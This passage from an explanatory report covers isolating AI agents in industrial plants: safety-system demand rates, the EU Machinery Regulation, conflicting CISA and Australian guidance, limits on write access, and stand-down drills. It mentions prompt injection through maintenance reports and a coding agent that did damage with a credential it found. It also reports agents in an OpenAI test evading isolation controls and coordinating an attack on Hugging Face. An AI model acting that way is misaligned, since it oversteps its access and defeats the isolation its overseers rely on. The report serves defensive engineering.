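If the handover to the fallback controller is rough during an isolation and the level rises toward the float switch, an operator might be tempted to disable the switch to avoid a trip. But the switch matters more than usual then, because the plant is running on an unfamiliar controller and may have an intruder. The operator in the Japanese reactor accident also released an interlock for an understandable reason. An isolation plan should therefore forbid improvised bypasses.

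Frequent isolations can also undermine the calculations behind a safety system. IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the control system fails at that rate and the float switch fails on one demand in 100, an overflow happens about once in 1,100 years.

In an earlier example, a single detector caused 53 false isolations a year. If one in 100 of them ends with the level reaching the float switch, they add 0.53 demands a year, and the tank overflows about once in 160 years. The float switch is as reliable as before, but it has to act seven times as often. Engineers who connect an agent should therefore count its isolations among the causes of demands on the safety system.

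### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work.

Besides the rules on lost connections and emergency stops, the regulation has requirements for control systems that fit an agent on a robot cell well:

- A control system has to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.
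- Faults in its hardware or logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of safety functions in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

The requirement to be able to correct the machine at all times comes closest to a duty to make isolation possible, but it includes no time limit and no reference to a fallback controller.

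An independent body must also assess some machine-learning systems. A European Parliament summary lists safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, and machinery with such systems embedded, where machine learning ensures a safety function. An agent that only chooses the robot's movements, while conventional safety logic guards the cell, seems to fall outside this rule. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial as well as a technical reason to keep agents out of safety functions.

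The regulation mostly concerns new machines, but a company that adds an agent to an old robot cell could take on the manufacturer's duties if the addition creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the cell needs new protective measures as a result. In a chemical plant, the regulation covers machines such as the stirrer and the coolant pump, but not how to control the reaction.

### Where the requirements conflict

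The most obvious conflict is over speed. The Australian Signals Directorate wants an agent to lose permissions automatically, while CISA puts uninterrupted operation first and wants security staff to coordinate with process engineers. If an intruder used the agent to stop the coolant on the example reactor, restoring full cooling within about six minutes could still save the reactor. A four-minute phone call between the security team and the control room would use up most of that time.

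Cutting the agent off immediately doesn't help either if the PLC holds the last setpoint, because the coolant then stays off. An automatic block that also starts the PLC's temperature loop meets both demands, because the agent loses access within seconds and the reactor keeps running under a controller that the process engineers approved months earlier.

CISA's advice on changes can also slow the response to an emergency. The agency wants every change in a plant, including changes to security policies, to go through formal engineering, safety and operational reviews. A firewall rule written during an attack can't go through these reviews in time. The plant can avoid this problem by reviewing an emergency blocking rule in advance, so that the security team only has to switch it on.

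The rules on credentials are harder to reconcile. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a central service check an agent's identity and permissions at every request. In a plant, a fault in that service would isolate every healthy agent at once, and operators would have to supervise all the fallback controllers as they took over.

The operators' own access must not depend on the same service. CISA calls emergency access non-negotiable and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the normal checks for a limited time, with detailed logging. The passwords for these accounts must be stored where the agent can't read them, because the coding agent at PocketOS did its damage with a credential it found in an unrelated file.

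The Australian guide also suggests interrupting long-running tasks to disrupt malicious ones. This is sensible for a program that searches files, but on the reactor, an interruption between raising the feed and raising the coolant would start the slow overheating described earlier. Interrupting the agent avoids this hazard only if the PLC runs the sequence at the agent's request.

A plant with no fallback can't contain its AI agent quickly and also keep running, so its owner has to weigh the consequences of a shutdown against the probability that the agent is faulty. CISA's guide on AI calls for a fallback for every process that uses AI, which implies that no plant should be in this position.

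### The case against write access

The simplest way to prevent an agent's isolation from creating a hazard is never to let the agent send commands to the plant. The plant sends out data, the agent analyses it elsewhere, and an operator or a conventional controller acts on the results. CISA prefers this kind of design for AI in general because it avoids a permanent connection into the control network that an intruder could use.

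CISA warns that problems caused by AI in active control can escalate before operators notice, and that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Unlike a PID controller, an LLM agent can also be misled by text it reads, such as a false sentence in a maintenance report or instructions hidden there by an attacker (prompt injection).

CISA asks owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to be cautious where they allow it, but does not ban it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises using agents only for low-risk tasks, which is stricter in effect because few setpoint changes on a chemical reactor are low-risk.

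Companies that use AI for control have good arguments against requiring operators to enter every recommendation by hand. Google's operators found this laborious. An agent that makes a recommendation every five minutes produces 96 in an eight-hour shift. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes more than three hours, and approving them faster provides little protection. At Yokkaichi, a person can't operate both valves at once, so an advisory version would lose much of the benefit. Conventional optimisers have also written setpoints for decades, within fixed limits and backed by a separate safety system.

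This reply is convincing for a narrow controller with years of routine use, like the one at Yokkaichi, but much weaker for LLM agents. The public evidence on LLM agents is mostly from simulations, plus a few live tests such as Joo and Kim's. In Alhazmi's simulations, the agents often intervened when no action was needed.

For now, most plants should probably use LLM agents only to give advice or request prepared recipes. An agent could later get write access to one setpoint at a time, starting with setpoints that can do little harm and have a tested fallback. Withholding write access doesn't remove all the danger, because a hijacked agent can still recommend a level of 4.4 metres to a busy operator. But operators can isolate an agent that only advises without leaving any valve uncontrolled.

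### Rehearsing an isolation

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. It recommends that agents get no access until they pass the drill.

The drill has to include agents working as a team because of an incident in July 2026. Agents in an internal OpenAI security test got around the controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so ordinary industrial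 agents may behave much better. Still, testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this kind of cooperation.

A plant needs a broader drill, because all the agents could stop perfectly while the tank overflows. For the tank, the crew could require that:

- the gateway accepts no command from the agent, its copies or its helper agents after the order;
- no commands are left waiting in a queue;
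- the level stays between 2.7 and 3.3 metres;
- the operator on shift can name the controller now in charge and the agent's last settings;
- the float switch never has to act.

The crew should run the drill once by asking the agent to stop and once by blocking it without warning, because an agent's compliance with a request doesn't show whether the crew can stop a hijacked agent that ignores it.

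CISA advises owners to start with quick, simple tests of an AI system, then test it on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the plant. The same order works for isolation drills. A simulator can easily run hundreds of them, but a drill at a random moment would rarely interrupt a recipe change, so engineers should deliberately cut off the simulated agent between the change's two commands.

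In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real PLC and gateway control a simulated tank. The test can reveal a watchdog with the wrong delay, a session that stays open too long, or a bad starting value for the fallback controller. It won't reveal a valve that dirt has slowed or a handwheel that nobody can reach.

A planned maintenance outage is a good time to look for such problems. The crew can fill the tank with water, let the agent control the real valve and then disconnect the agent. An overflow would do little harm. But the crew is expecting the test and the neighbouring units are idle, so it's still worth disconnecting the agent during normal production afterwards. During that drill, the safety system has to stay active, and the crew should agree beforehand on the tank level at which they will stop.

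Live drills alone can't prove that isolation is reliable. CISA asks organizations to test their incident plans at least once a year. After ten yearly drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row. Only a simulator or a test bench can provide that many in a reasonable time, and only for the faults that engineers have built into it.

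The calculation is also valid only if nothing changes between drills. A new model, a supplier's update or an edited PLC program can make the earlier successes irrelevant, so the plant should repeat the drill after each change, even if the yearly test was recent.
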